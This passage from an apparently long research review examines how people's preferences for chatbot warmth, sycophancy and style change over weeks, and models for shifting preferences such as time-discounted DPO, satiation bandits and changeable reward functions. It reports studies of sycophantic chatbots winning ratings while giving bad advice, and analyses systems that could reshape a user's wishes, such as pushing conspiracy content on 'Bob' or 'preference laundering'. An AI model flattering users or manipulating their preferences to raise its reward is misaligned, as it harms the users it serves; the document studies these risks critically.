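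The better evidence for increased wanting is that, after a month with a warm version of the chatbot, people rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future 5.8 points higher than people who had used a cold one. The groups were randomly assigned, and the comparison accounted for participants' intentions before the trial. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no significant difference a month later.

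### The 23% and the one in 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant, using likeability and engagingness for liking, and separation distress for wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, we would expect about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) to show both. The actual share was smaller, so liking and wanting tended to move together in this trial.

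The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small. Since distress rose mainly in the last week, some of the 23% may have been reacting to the end of the trial.

The comparison between versions is more informative, because everyone faced the same ending. The researchers express it as the number of people who would have to use a warm version instead of a cold one to produce one extra case of the pattern:

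people per extra case = 1 / (share with warm version − share with cold version)

The answer was 23, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one, or about six cases instead of five in a group of 23. The number 23 appears in both results by coincidence.

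There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. These cases are not diagnoses of addiction. The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

### Do first impressions overstate lasting approval?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use for training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth. Their results support this as a claim about how strong the preference is. They don't show that people prefer the wrong version in a first session, since the warm versions were still more engaging on average after four weeks.

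If the warm versions' lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. But the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings, and a real decline might level off. Only a longer trial could show whether the cold versions would eventually overtake the warm ones.

The size of a preference matters when training trades one quality against another. Suppose warmth adds 1 point to an answer's Bradley-Terry score in a first session, and better content adds 0.6. About 60% of people would then choose a warm answer over a plain one with better content. If the value of warmth later shrank by 62%, as its lead in engagingness did, it would add only 0.38 points, and about 45% would choose the warm answer. A reward model trained on first-session choices would still score the warm answer higher.

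This example assumes that ratings and choices behave alike. In the trial, each person rated a single version, but annotators usually compare two answers side by side, which may make a difference in warmth more noticeable. The model was also much smaller than the leading systems of its time, and people might tire of a more capable chatbot's warmth more slowly. Because participants were paid to return, we don't know who would have come back on their own.

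### Agreement may wear off more slowly than warmth

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group used no chatbot. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so they differed mainly in whether they agreed with the user.

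People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, that feeling declined with every version. People also consistently rated the sycophantic version more helpful than the other two, whereas warmth made no difference to helpfulness in the UK trial.

The two trials differed in their topics, AI models and questions, any of which could explain the contrast. Or people may tire of a chatbot's jokes and displays of feeling but not of its agreement. The warm versions in the UK trial were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't test this idea.

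If it is right, collecting preferences after a month would not prevent sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. A chatbot that encouraged the user could get high ratings for helpfulness in both the first and last sessions while giving bad advice.

A separate experiment shows how such a preference would enter training data. After short conversations with all three versions, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants who chose it were more likely than the rest to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

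The three-week trial also found effects that ratings of a chatbot's answers can't capture. Participants with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was also smaller. This shift appeared early and lasted until the end of the trial.

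### The ChatGPT trial

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a similar trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report whom participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues. People answered separately for AI and for humans, so they could choose both:

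| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People's choices hardly changed in the non-personal group, so using ChatGPT every day was not enough to change them. This agrees with the UK trial, where emotional conversations increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones.

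The groups differed before the trial began, which is one weakness. If they were about equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap as large as 31.6% versus 20.2%. The difference between the groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choices. The results also don't show whether people liked ChatGPT less over time, so they can't confirm that liking and wanting separate.

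The effect of a single conversation is less clear. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In the UK trial, one emotional conversation had no significant effect on intentions a month later. This may mean the immediate shift fades, but the UK researchers compared topics and versions of a chatbot rather than comparing a chatbot with a person.

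The MIT and OpenAI researchers also looked at how outcomes varied with daily use. Participants chose how long to talk, so any link between use and loneliness could arise because lonely people used the chatbot more.

### Longer trials and who stays in them

Longer studies have more trouble keeping participants. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Participants' ratings of the chatbot rose modestly with repeated use, and an empathetic manner did not consistently change them. But 18 participants did not complete the six weeks. If the people who left liked the chatbot least, the average rating could rise even if no individual's rating changed.

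*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Only 439 replied to the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots, so wanting does not always persist. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so other changes in people's lives could explain the link.

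Studies have found different effects of chatbots on loneliness. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes research in which severely lonely students in China used Replika, a companion chatbot, and were less lonely after one, three and five months. Fortune (2026) mentions a study in which first-year students texted every day with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" and became no less lonely. The effect may depend on how lonely people are at the start.

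A control group should have a daily routine similar to that of the chatbot group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the chatbot from that of doing a daily task and answering surveys.

### What a single session can tell a reward model

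A single session seems to get the direction of people's preference about warmth right but overstate its strength. To correct this, developers need to give warmth less weight relative to other qualities, which lowering every score wouldn't do. They could ask a smaller group of people to use warmer and colder versions of the chatbot for a month, and use the change in the gap between the versions' scores to estimate how much less warmth should count. The correction might differ between topics and between moderate and extreme warmth.

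First impressions were a better guide to how warmth affects perceived helpfulness, because that comparison stayed stable for four weeks. But stable ratings don't prove that advice is useful. Buyers in the shopping experiment thought much less of some advice once they learned the outcome.

A single session provides the least evidence about wanting, which can depend on weeks of use. Even a perfect measure of wanting would not show whether developers should reward it. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them, or because using it has changed what they want. Developers therefore need to record liking, wanting and benefit separately, instead of treating frequent use as a sign of all three.

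## Models of preferences that change

The standard Bradley-Terry formula gives an answer the same score on a user's first day as on their thirtieth. Several groups of researchers have replaced the fixed score with one that can change. Their models differ in what they take to be the cause:

| Type of model | What changes the score | What the data must record besides the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar drift | The date | When each person chose |
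| Satiation | What the person has recently consumed | Everything they consumed, in order |
| Learning | What the person has found out | What happened after each choice |
| Moods | The person's current state | Several linked choices from one sitting |

### Giving old labels less weight

Preferences can shift over calendar time because of cultural trends, new generations or sudden events, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to this kind of change. They start from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which the score r depends on the time t as well as on the answer:

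P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B, t) − r(A, t)))

A developer wants the scores for the present time T, but most of the labels are older. The new method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), therefore multiplies the usual DPO penalty for each pair by a weight that depends on the label's age:

loss = sum over all pairs of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(chosen over rejected))

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest time step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. If γ is 0.95, a label from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much as the latest ones, and one from 50 steps earlier about 8% as much. If γ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

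Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels every week for 100 weeks. Everyone prefers answer A for the first 80 weeks and answer B for the last 20. Under ordinary fitting, A gets the higher score because 80% of the labels favour it. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 weeks carry 65% of the total weight, so B scores higher, but by only 0.6 points, as if 35% of people still preferred A. With γ at 0.99, the last 20 weeks carry only 29% of the weight and A still scores higher.

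A lower γ follows a change faster but relies on fewer labels, so the scores contain more noise. Son and colleagues derive a compromise for a simplified class of models:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B is an upper limit on how far the true parameters move in total, d is the number of parameters, and T is the number of time steps. The method requires B in advance, and a developer is unlikely to know it.

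The theory also gives an upper limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. Apart from minor terms, this limit is proportional to d × √B / n^(1/4), where B is the total drift and n is the number of labels. If B stays the same, halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels. If people's preferences keep changing at a steady pace, B grows along with n, so adding more years of data raises the limit.

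### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues created the preference changes in their data themselves. In one experiment, they gradually replaced American opinions on global survey questions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 time steps. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7b on this data. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences for over 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Simply adding the time step to each prompt made little difference.

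In another experiment, they labelled pairs of answers with one existing reward model up to a certain date and another after it. NS-DPO's lead reached about 20 percentage points when most of the preferences reversed shortly before the present. When 70% or fewer reversed, the two methods performed about equally well, as they did with no drift. In a third dataset, the labels gradually shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO led by over 10 points.

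These experiments show that the method can follow a change of a known kind, but not how fast real annotators' preferences drift, because none of them used dated human labels. For the sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, the researchers set γ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer would have to guess the date or try several values of γ on recent labels.

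### Deciding which labels are out of date

Discounting by date treats everyone's old labels alike, although some people may not have changed their minds. *PEARL* (2026) addresses this with a method for selective forgetting. In its main experiments, the preferences of some simulated users reverse abruptly. In a more gradual test, 75% of users changed over the first three of ten rounds and then stopped changing. *PEARL* finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method, which always chose what looked best at the time. The paper leaves out endless steady drift on the grounds that real preferences settle down, a claim that needs evidence.

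*SPRInG* (2026) personalises language models by scoring how new each interaction is and retraining only on those that seem to indicate real drift. A single unusual request can look like a change in taste. A system that waits for more evidence makes fewer such mistakes but reacts later. Some delay is unavoidable in any case. *PREFER* (2026) tested a program that summarises product reviews on a simulated user whose interest moved from one aspect of the products to another. The program's estimates of that interest lagged because it received feedback only after each summary.

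A chatbot can also keep a written record of what a user likes and correct it when they change their mind, as in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026). But it then has to use the current entry. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 language models on 4,245 questions about users with long histories. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. The best model answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing.

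Some labels perhaps shouldn't lose weight as they age. With a single discount factor, a label against helping a poisoner loses weight as quickly as a label against emojis. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, distinguishes between how much new preferences should override old ones and whether safety rules should take priority over both.

Some companies do have real preference labels with dates. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers repeatedly retrained its reward models on new batches of preferences. Each new batch improved predictions for that batch but barely improved them for earlier batches, which the paper interprets as a sign that the batches contain distinct preference patterns. The developers kept the annotation guidelines almost constant, so changes in the instructions are an unlikely cause. But the product was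 also changing, so the differences between batches may not come from changes in people's tastes.

### Satiation that builds up and wears off

A discount based on dates can't represent someone who is tired of pizza on Tuesday and wants it again on Saturday. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, proposed a model for such cases. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns how good it was only after picking it. Researchers use bandits to study recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or other items for a user. The standard version assumes that each option has a fixed average reward. In a rebounding bandit, the reward depends on recent consumption:

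reward = base value − sensitivity × satiation

next satiation = decay factor × (current satiation + 1 if the person has just had the item)

The decay factor is the share of satiation that remains after one time step. Satiation starts at zero, and the full model adds random noise to it.

Suppose a canteen can serve one of two desserts each day, and the decay factor is 0.5 for both. Dessert A has a base value of 8 and a sensitivity of 2. Dessert B has a base value of 7 and a sensitivity of 0.2. If the canteen serves the same dessert every day, a diner's enjoyment changes as follows:

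| Serving | Satiation | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 6.85 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 6.25 | 6.83 |
| Long run | 1 | 6 | 6.8 |

A single tasting would favour A. B is more enjoyable from the third serving, and its total overtakes A's on the fifth day.

Alternating the desserts gives satiation with each one an extra day to fade. Satiation at each serving then settles at the value s for which s = 0.5 × 0.5 × (s + 1), which is 1/3. A gives 8 − 2/3 = 7.33 and B gives 7 − 0.2/3 = 6.93, so the average is 7.13 a day, which is higher than for either dessert served alone.

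### Planning ahead

Serving A once and then B twice is better still, with an average of 7.16. A canteen that always served whichever dessert was more enjoyable that day would not follow this plan, because A is more enjoyable again after one day's rest. Waiting a second day to serve A reduces enjoyment slightly that day but increases it by more later.

Liu and colleagues prove that choosing the best item at each moment is optimal if all items have the same base value, sensitivity and decay factor. The program then rotates through them. With unequal items it may need to plan ahead, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. In a simulation with five items and 30 time steps, finding the best complete plan took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took less than two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

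To estimate the sensitivity and decay factor, the program first serves the same item many times in a row. For dessert A, the ratings are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 below the first rating. Each drop is half the previous one plus 1, so the decay factor is 0.5. The 1 is the decay factor times the sensitivity, so the sensitivity is 2. With noisy data, the program estimates both values by regression. In simulations, its errors were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of servings, as the theory predicts.

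This method assumes evenly spaced servings and treats the first rating as the exact base value. Real first ratings contain error, as the repeated ratings of vanilla ice cream showed. An error there would shift every later fall. The model also treats items as unrelated, so it predicts that a diner tired of one restaurant's pizza would still fully enjoy another's. Liu and colleagues name this as a gap to fill.

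This model can't produce a mere exposure effect, because exposure can only lower enjoyment. It can imitate boredom if the decay factor is close to 1. At 0.98 a day, for example, satiation takes 34 days to halve. The model would need two satiation terms with different decay factors to represent someone who is both full after lunch and bored after months of the same lunches.

*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) models enjoyment as depending only on how many times in a row a person has had an item or, if they have stopped, on how long ago. The program estimates a separate value for each case instead of using a fixed formula. Enjoyment can therefore rise and fall with the length of the break, as it might for music that someone wants only at weekends.

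The tradeoff for this flexibility is a short memory. After one day without pizza, the model treats a person who has had one pizza the same as a person who has had ten in a row. With a decay factor of 0.5, the rebounding model would instead give the first person a satiation level of 0.25 and the second a level of 0.5.

Laforgue and colleagues also show that a program can do very badly if it doesn't plan ahead. Suppose one of two items gives a reward of 1 after a break but only 0.01 when repeated, and the other always gives 0. A program that always takes the larger immediate reward collects about 2 points in 100 rounds, while one that alternates between the items collects 50.

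### A field test with comics

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests whether real people's enjoyment stays fixed, as standard bandit algorithms assume. Four of the researchers had earlier worked on rebounding bandits. In the study, 360 online workers each read 50 comics from five series and rated them from 1 to 9, all in less than half an hour. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed attention checks, such as counting the characters in a comic.

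The key comparison was between two randomly assigned groups who read the same comics, ten from each of five series. One group of 40 rotated through the series, while the other, of 38, read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. The comics within a series always came in the same order. If enjoyment didn't depend on what people had read before, both groups should have given each series about the same average rating.

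To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled participants between the two groups 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. They also analysed heavy readers, who read comics every day, separately from light readers:

| Series | Rotating group's rating minus the other group's | Probability by chance | Difference among heavy readers | Difference among light readers |
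|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, liberal | +0.57 | below 0.001 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | 0.004 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | 0.025 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gags | +0.13 | 0.275 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | 0.694 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences were not fixed, because three of the five differences were significant at the 10% level after correcting for five tests. At the more usual 5% level, with the same correction, only the differences in the two political series are significant.

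The reported probabilities may also be too small. Total scores in the rotating group ranged from about 216 to 417. If that range covers 95% of the group, people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Two groups of this size would then typically differ by about a quarter of a point by chance, and the groups differed by much more than that only on the political series.

The opposite results for heavy and light readers are harder to interpret. Heavy readers might enjoy following one series for a while, whereas light readers might still be looking for something they like. But there were only 16 or 17 heavy readers in each group, and the same people rated all five series. If one group happened to contain more generous raters, its ratings would tend to be higher for all five.

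Even a real difference would not show that people had tired of a series. The group that read one series at a time read each in a single stretch of the session, so they were more tired in general by the last one. People could also like a series more or less because of its contrast with the one before it. Liu and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

### People who are still finding out what they like

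A person's choices can change even if their tastes do not, because they are still finding out how to satisfy them. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model such a person as keeping an estimate of how good each action is. In one version, the estimate is the average of the results so far:

new estimate = (n × old estimate + latest result) / (n + 1)

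Here n is the number of earlier tries. The person then chooses between actions by applying a rule like Bradley-Terry to their current estimates rather than to the true values. To use the model, researchers need to know the order of the choices and what the person experienced after each one.

A learner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and either one gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer a button, so we can't infer from their choices which fruit they like. A beginner who presses the left button and gets an apple is more likely to press left again if they like apples, so their next choice is evidence of their preference. The formula gives a 73% chance that they press left again if an apple is worth 1 point to them, and a 27% chance if it is worth −1.

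Giles and Chan also simulated people moving around a small grid with two rewards, whose values gave 25 possible sets of preferences. The program started by giving each set a probability of 4%. When it wrongly assumed that a person wasn't learning, it still gave the true preferences barely more than 4% after 181 journeys. Mistakes about how the person learned did less harm. In one case, the probability of the true preferences stayed at 20% or more for most of the learning rules the program could assume.

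The errors from treating a learner's preferences as fixed were largest in the early journeys, which supports giving people practice before recording their answers. The model also fits an annotator who misreads the instructions on the first day and understands them by the third. However, the simulated people followed known rules exactly. *Assistive Bandits*, an earlier paper by Chan and other co-authors, modeled a narrower case in which people learn only how rewarding each option is.

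### People who switch between moods

Somebody may want short answers when busy and chatty ones when relaxed, and switch between the two several times a day. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives a person a separate reward function for each mood. For a choice between two options, the formula is

P(A over B in mood m) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B, m) − r(A, m)))

A further formula describes how one mood leads to the next:

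P(next mood is k) is proportional to G(m, k) × e^(u(k))

G(m, k) is the person's natural tendency to move from mood m to mood k, and u(k) is how useful mood k would have been in what just happened. In Bıyık's example, another car cuts off a calm driver, who thinks a more aggressive style would have prevented it and may become aggressive. If the driver's natural tendencies to stay calm and to become aggressive are equal, and aggression would have been 1 point more useful, the chance of switching is 73%.

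Single comparisons can hide such moods. Suppose a user prefers the short answer by 2 points when busy and the chatty one by 2 points when relaxed. In either mood, the user picks the preferred answer 88% of the time. If the two moods are equally common, the labels split evenly between the two answers, just as they do when two groups of annotators want opposite things. But two choices within one sitting would agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% for choices from separate sittings.

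Bıyık therefore asks people for linked choices. They watch a driving clip that sets the mood, choose between two ways the drive could continue, then choose again from where their first choice ended. He tested the method in driving simulations. To use it, researchers must decide in advance how many moods there are and which features of the driving matter. Chatbot developers have no comparable list of features, and they rarely collect linked choices.

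### Telling the causes apart

If a user's ratings of a chatbot fall from 7 to 6 over a month, nearly all of these models can account for it. So can a change in how the person uses the rating scale. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help, as a simple equation shows:

rating = starting level + a × calendar date + b × days of use

If everyone starts on the same day, the date and the days of use go up together, so we can estimate only the sum of a and b. A fall of 1 point a month could come from calendar drift, exposure, or any mixture of the two.

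Three additions to the study would help. New users could join at each date, experienced users could take a few days' rest, and everyone could occasionally rate anchor items, which are fixed answers unrelated to the style under test. Each cause predicts a different pattern in the final week:

| Cause of the fall from 7 to 6 | Rating by new users | Rating after a few days' rest | Ratings of anchor items by experienced users |
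|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar drift in taste for the style | 6 | 6 | Unchanged |
| Satiation | 7 | 7 | Unchanged |
| Boredom | 7 | About 6 | Unchanged |
| Stricter use of the scale | 7 | 6 | Lower |

A study needs the new users to distinguish drift from boredom, the rest period to distinguish satiation from boredom, and the anchor items to distinguish boredom from a stricter use of the scale.

Each design has a weakness. People who join late may differ from those who joined early, so researchers should recruit everyone at once and assign starting dates at random. Anchor items can become boring if people see them often. Anything that changes a person during the rest period, such as trying a rival chatbot, can look like recovery or prevent it. If several causes act at once, the ratings will fall between the values in the table.

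Rolls and de Waal's study of a refugee camp already combined some of these checks. Newcomers to the camp were the equivalent of new chatbot users, and the market foods were the equivalent of anchors. Neither these checks nor a rest period would rule out learning, so the chatbot's advice also has to stay equally useful throughout.

A developer who misjudges why preferences changed may apply the wrong correction. Suppose users tire of a chatbot's friendly opening because they have seen it many times, but the developer attributes the change to calendar drift and discounts the older labels. The reward model then learns mostly from these users, and training removes the opening for new users who would have liked it. If the cause is drift but the developer assumes satiation, the chatbot will bring the opening back after a rest, when users no longer want it. If the cause is a passing mood, discounting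 older labels favours whichever mood people were in most recently.

### Exposure history in current reward models

No published reward model for chatbots appears to take as input how many times a person has already seen a phrase or style. Many personalised models use a person's history as evidence of their taste. The most common method, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model some of the user's earlier comparisons as examples. The reward model in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a description of the user drawn from past conversations, such as a liking for numbers and concrete evidence. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives each user an individual mixture of shared reward functions. None of these methods distinguishes a user who has read an opening sentence once from a user with the same tastes who has read it a hundred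 times.

Giving an existing reward model a full log of a user's past conversations may not help either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that raw histories made reward models less accurate. The reward models did better when another model first turned the history into a list of things the user cared about.

*PEER* (2025), a method for training chatbots that give emotional support, comes closest to including an exposure term. It lowers the reward for an answer that resembles earlier messages in the conversation or other answers generated for the same prompt. The researchers added this because the chatbot became repetitive during training. The reduction is based on how similar the texts are, not on measurements of how quickly people tire of repetition, and it doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

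Two recent benchmarks test for repetition across separate requests. *OP-Bench* (2026) measures the similarity of a chatbot's answers to related questions, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks whether a chatbot stops mentioning a user's known preference after several mentions. Research on recommender systems goes beyond such tests by modeling repeated choices. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes models that predict repeat listening from how recently and how often a person has played a song. It also notes that many systems count repeated plays as a sign of liking without accounting for satiation.

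A developer could add a satiation term to the Bradley-Terry score of each stylistic habit. The friendly opening, for example, adds 0.4 points at first and subtracts 0.4 once people tire of it. If 90% of satiation remains from one session to the next, using the opening in every session raises satiation to 9, and a sensitivity of 0.089 points per unit of satiation produces the fall to −0.4. If the chatbot used the opening only in every fifth session, satiation would settle at about 1.4 and the opening would still add 0.27 points. To fit such a term, the developer would need a record of everything each user had read, including answers they didn't rate.

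## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose a café gives Marta a bitter drink with her lunch every day. She dislikes it at first, but within a week she prefers it to the lemonade she used to order. In *Effects of repeated exposure and health-related information on hedonic evaluation*, Stein, Nagai and colleagues (2003) report a similar, real case. People drank a bittersweet beverage once a day for seven days, and their liking ratings for it rose by 68%. Their ratings of control samples, which they tasted only in the laboratory, did not change.

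The café has to decide which of Marta's verdicts to follow. Say her enjoyment of the bitter drink starts at −3, rises by 1 point a day and settles at 3, while lemonade always gives her 1 point:

| What the café counts | Bitter drink | Lemonade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first verdict | −3 | 1 | Lemonade |
| Her verdict on day 7 | 3 | 1 | Bitter drink |
| The sum over 7 days | 0 | 7 | Lemonade |
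| The sum over 14 days | 21 | 14 | Bitter drink |

She gives the first verdict before the café has influenced her, and the later one once she knows both drinks well. The sum counts every lunch as she experienced it, but it favours the bitter drink only if she keeps coming for at least 11 days.

If the café earned more on the bitter drink and had served it daily to give Marta a taste for it, many people would trust her later verdict less, even though her enjoyment and every number in the table would be unchanged. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, suggests why. It argues that influence may be acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. A café could make a profit and still meet these conditions, for example by telling Marta about the profit and offering her lemonade each day. *Large Language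 Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the worse case, in which a system slowly shifts people's wishes towards its own ends while seeming to serve them.

### A decision process in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the café's problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, which has four parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

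Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can now change the person as well as the world, and each cognitive state has its own reward function:

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on action a, which takes the world from state s to state s′

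People can also judge moments when they will be in a different state. On her first day, Marta can say what she thinks of a future in which she enjoys the bitter drink.

Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The instruction "do what this person wants" then does not identify a policy, and the developer has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

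Carroll and colleagues argue that developers must choose which of a person's preferences count even if they use a single reward function that treats the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world. If the function scores each step by the person's state at that step, the developer has already chosen to maximise moment-by-moment reward. Otherwise, the developer still has to decide which version of the person should judge.

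### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system stops showing it, he goes back to his natural state. Bob's two reward functions disagree:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
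| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer maximises moment-by-moment reward, so that Bob judges each step as he is at the time. The first showing reaches natural Bob and costs 100 points. Every later showing reaches a conspiracy theorist and earns 100. Over H steps, the totals are

always show the content: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

always leave him alone: 10H

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 20 points and showing him the content earns 0. Over three steps, showing him the content earns 100 points and leaving him alone earns 30. Over ten steps, the scores are 800 and 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who can change once and cannot change back. Changing the person becomes optimal over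 a long enough period if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

Maximising Bob's initial reward function seems safer, but the result depends on his state when the developer collects his preferences. If he is in his natural state, he values ten steps of being left alone at 100 and ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, so the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, he values ten steps of the content at 1,000 and ten steps without it at −1,000, so the system keeps showing it. If he then somehow returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, it would ignore him and change him back. Collecting new preferences every month might not help, because the system would have kept him in a state where he asks for more. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

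Serving a person's initial reward function can also change them in a way that makes them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would not suit him. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then dislikes being a poet and receives a reward of −10 at each further step.

A defender of moment-by-moment reward could accept the result for Bob and say that if he gets 100 points from each showing, he may be better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up the rewards makes sense only if both versions of Bob measure reward in the same unit. We can't assume that they do, just as we can't assume that Bradley-Terry scores for two different people share a unit.

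Natural Bob could object more strongly by giving a lower rating. To stay as he is over ten steps, he would have to rate the first showing below −800. But the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues then use Bob's numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values the nudge at −100 when she is tired and at 100 once she has energy. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of the conspiracy content, although some would call the nudge paternalistic. A formula that uses only the rewards has to treat the two cases alike. The rewards don't include the differences between the cases, such as whether the content is true, just as Marta's enjoyment didn't include the café's profit.

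### Eight rules and the fault in each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which reward function should judge each step:

| Rule | Who judges | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
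| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in a bad start or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that path, and still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
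| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still change the person into someone else |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

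Looking further ahead caused the trouble with Bob, but looking less far ahead does not solve the problem in every case. Clickbait gets a high reward on the first click and then makes the user distrust the recommendations, so only a system that counts the later steps will avoid it.

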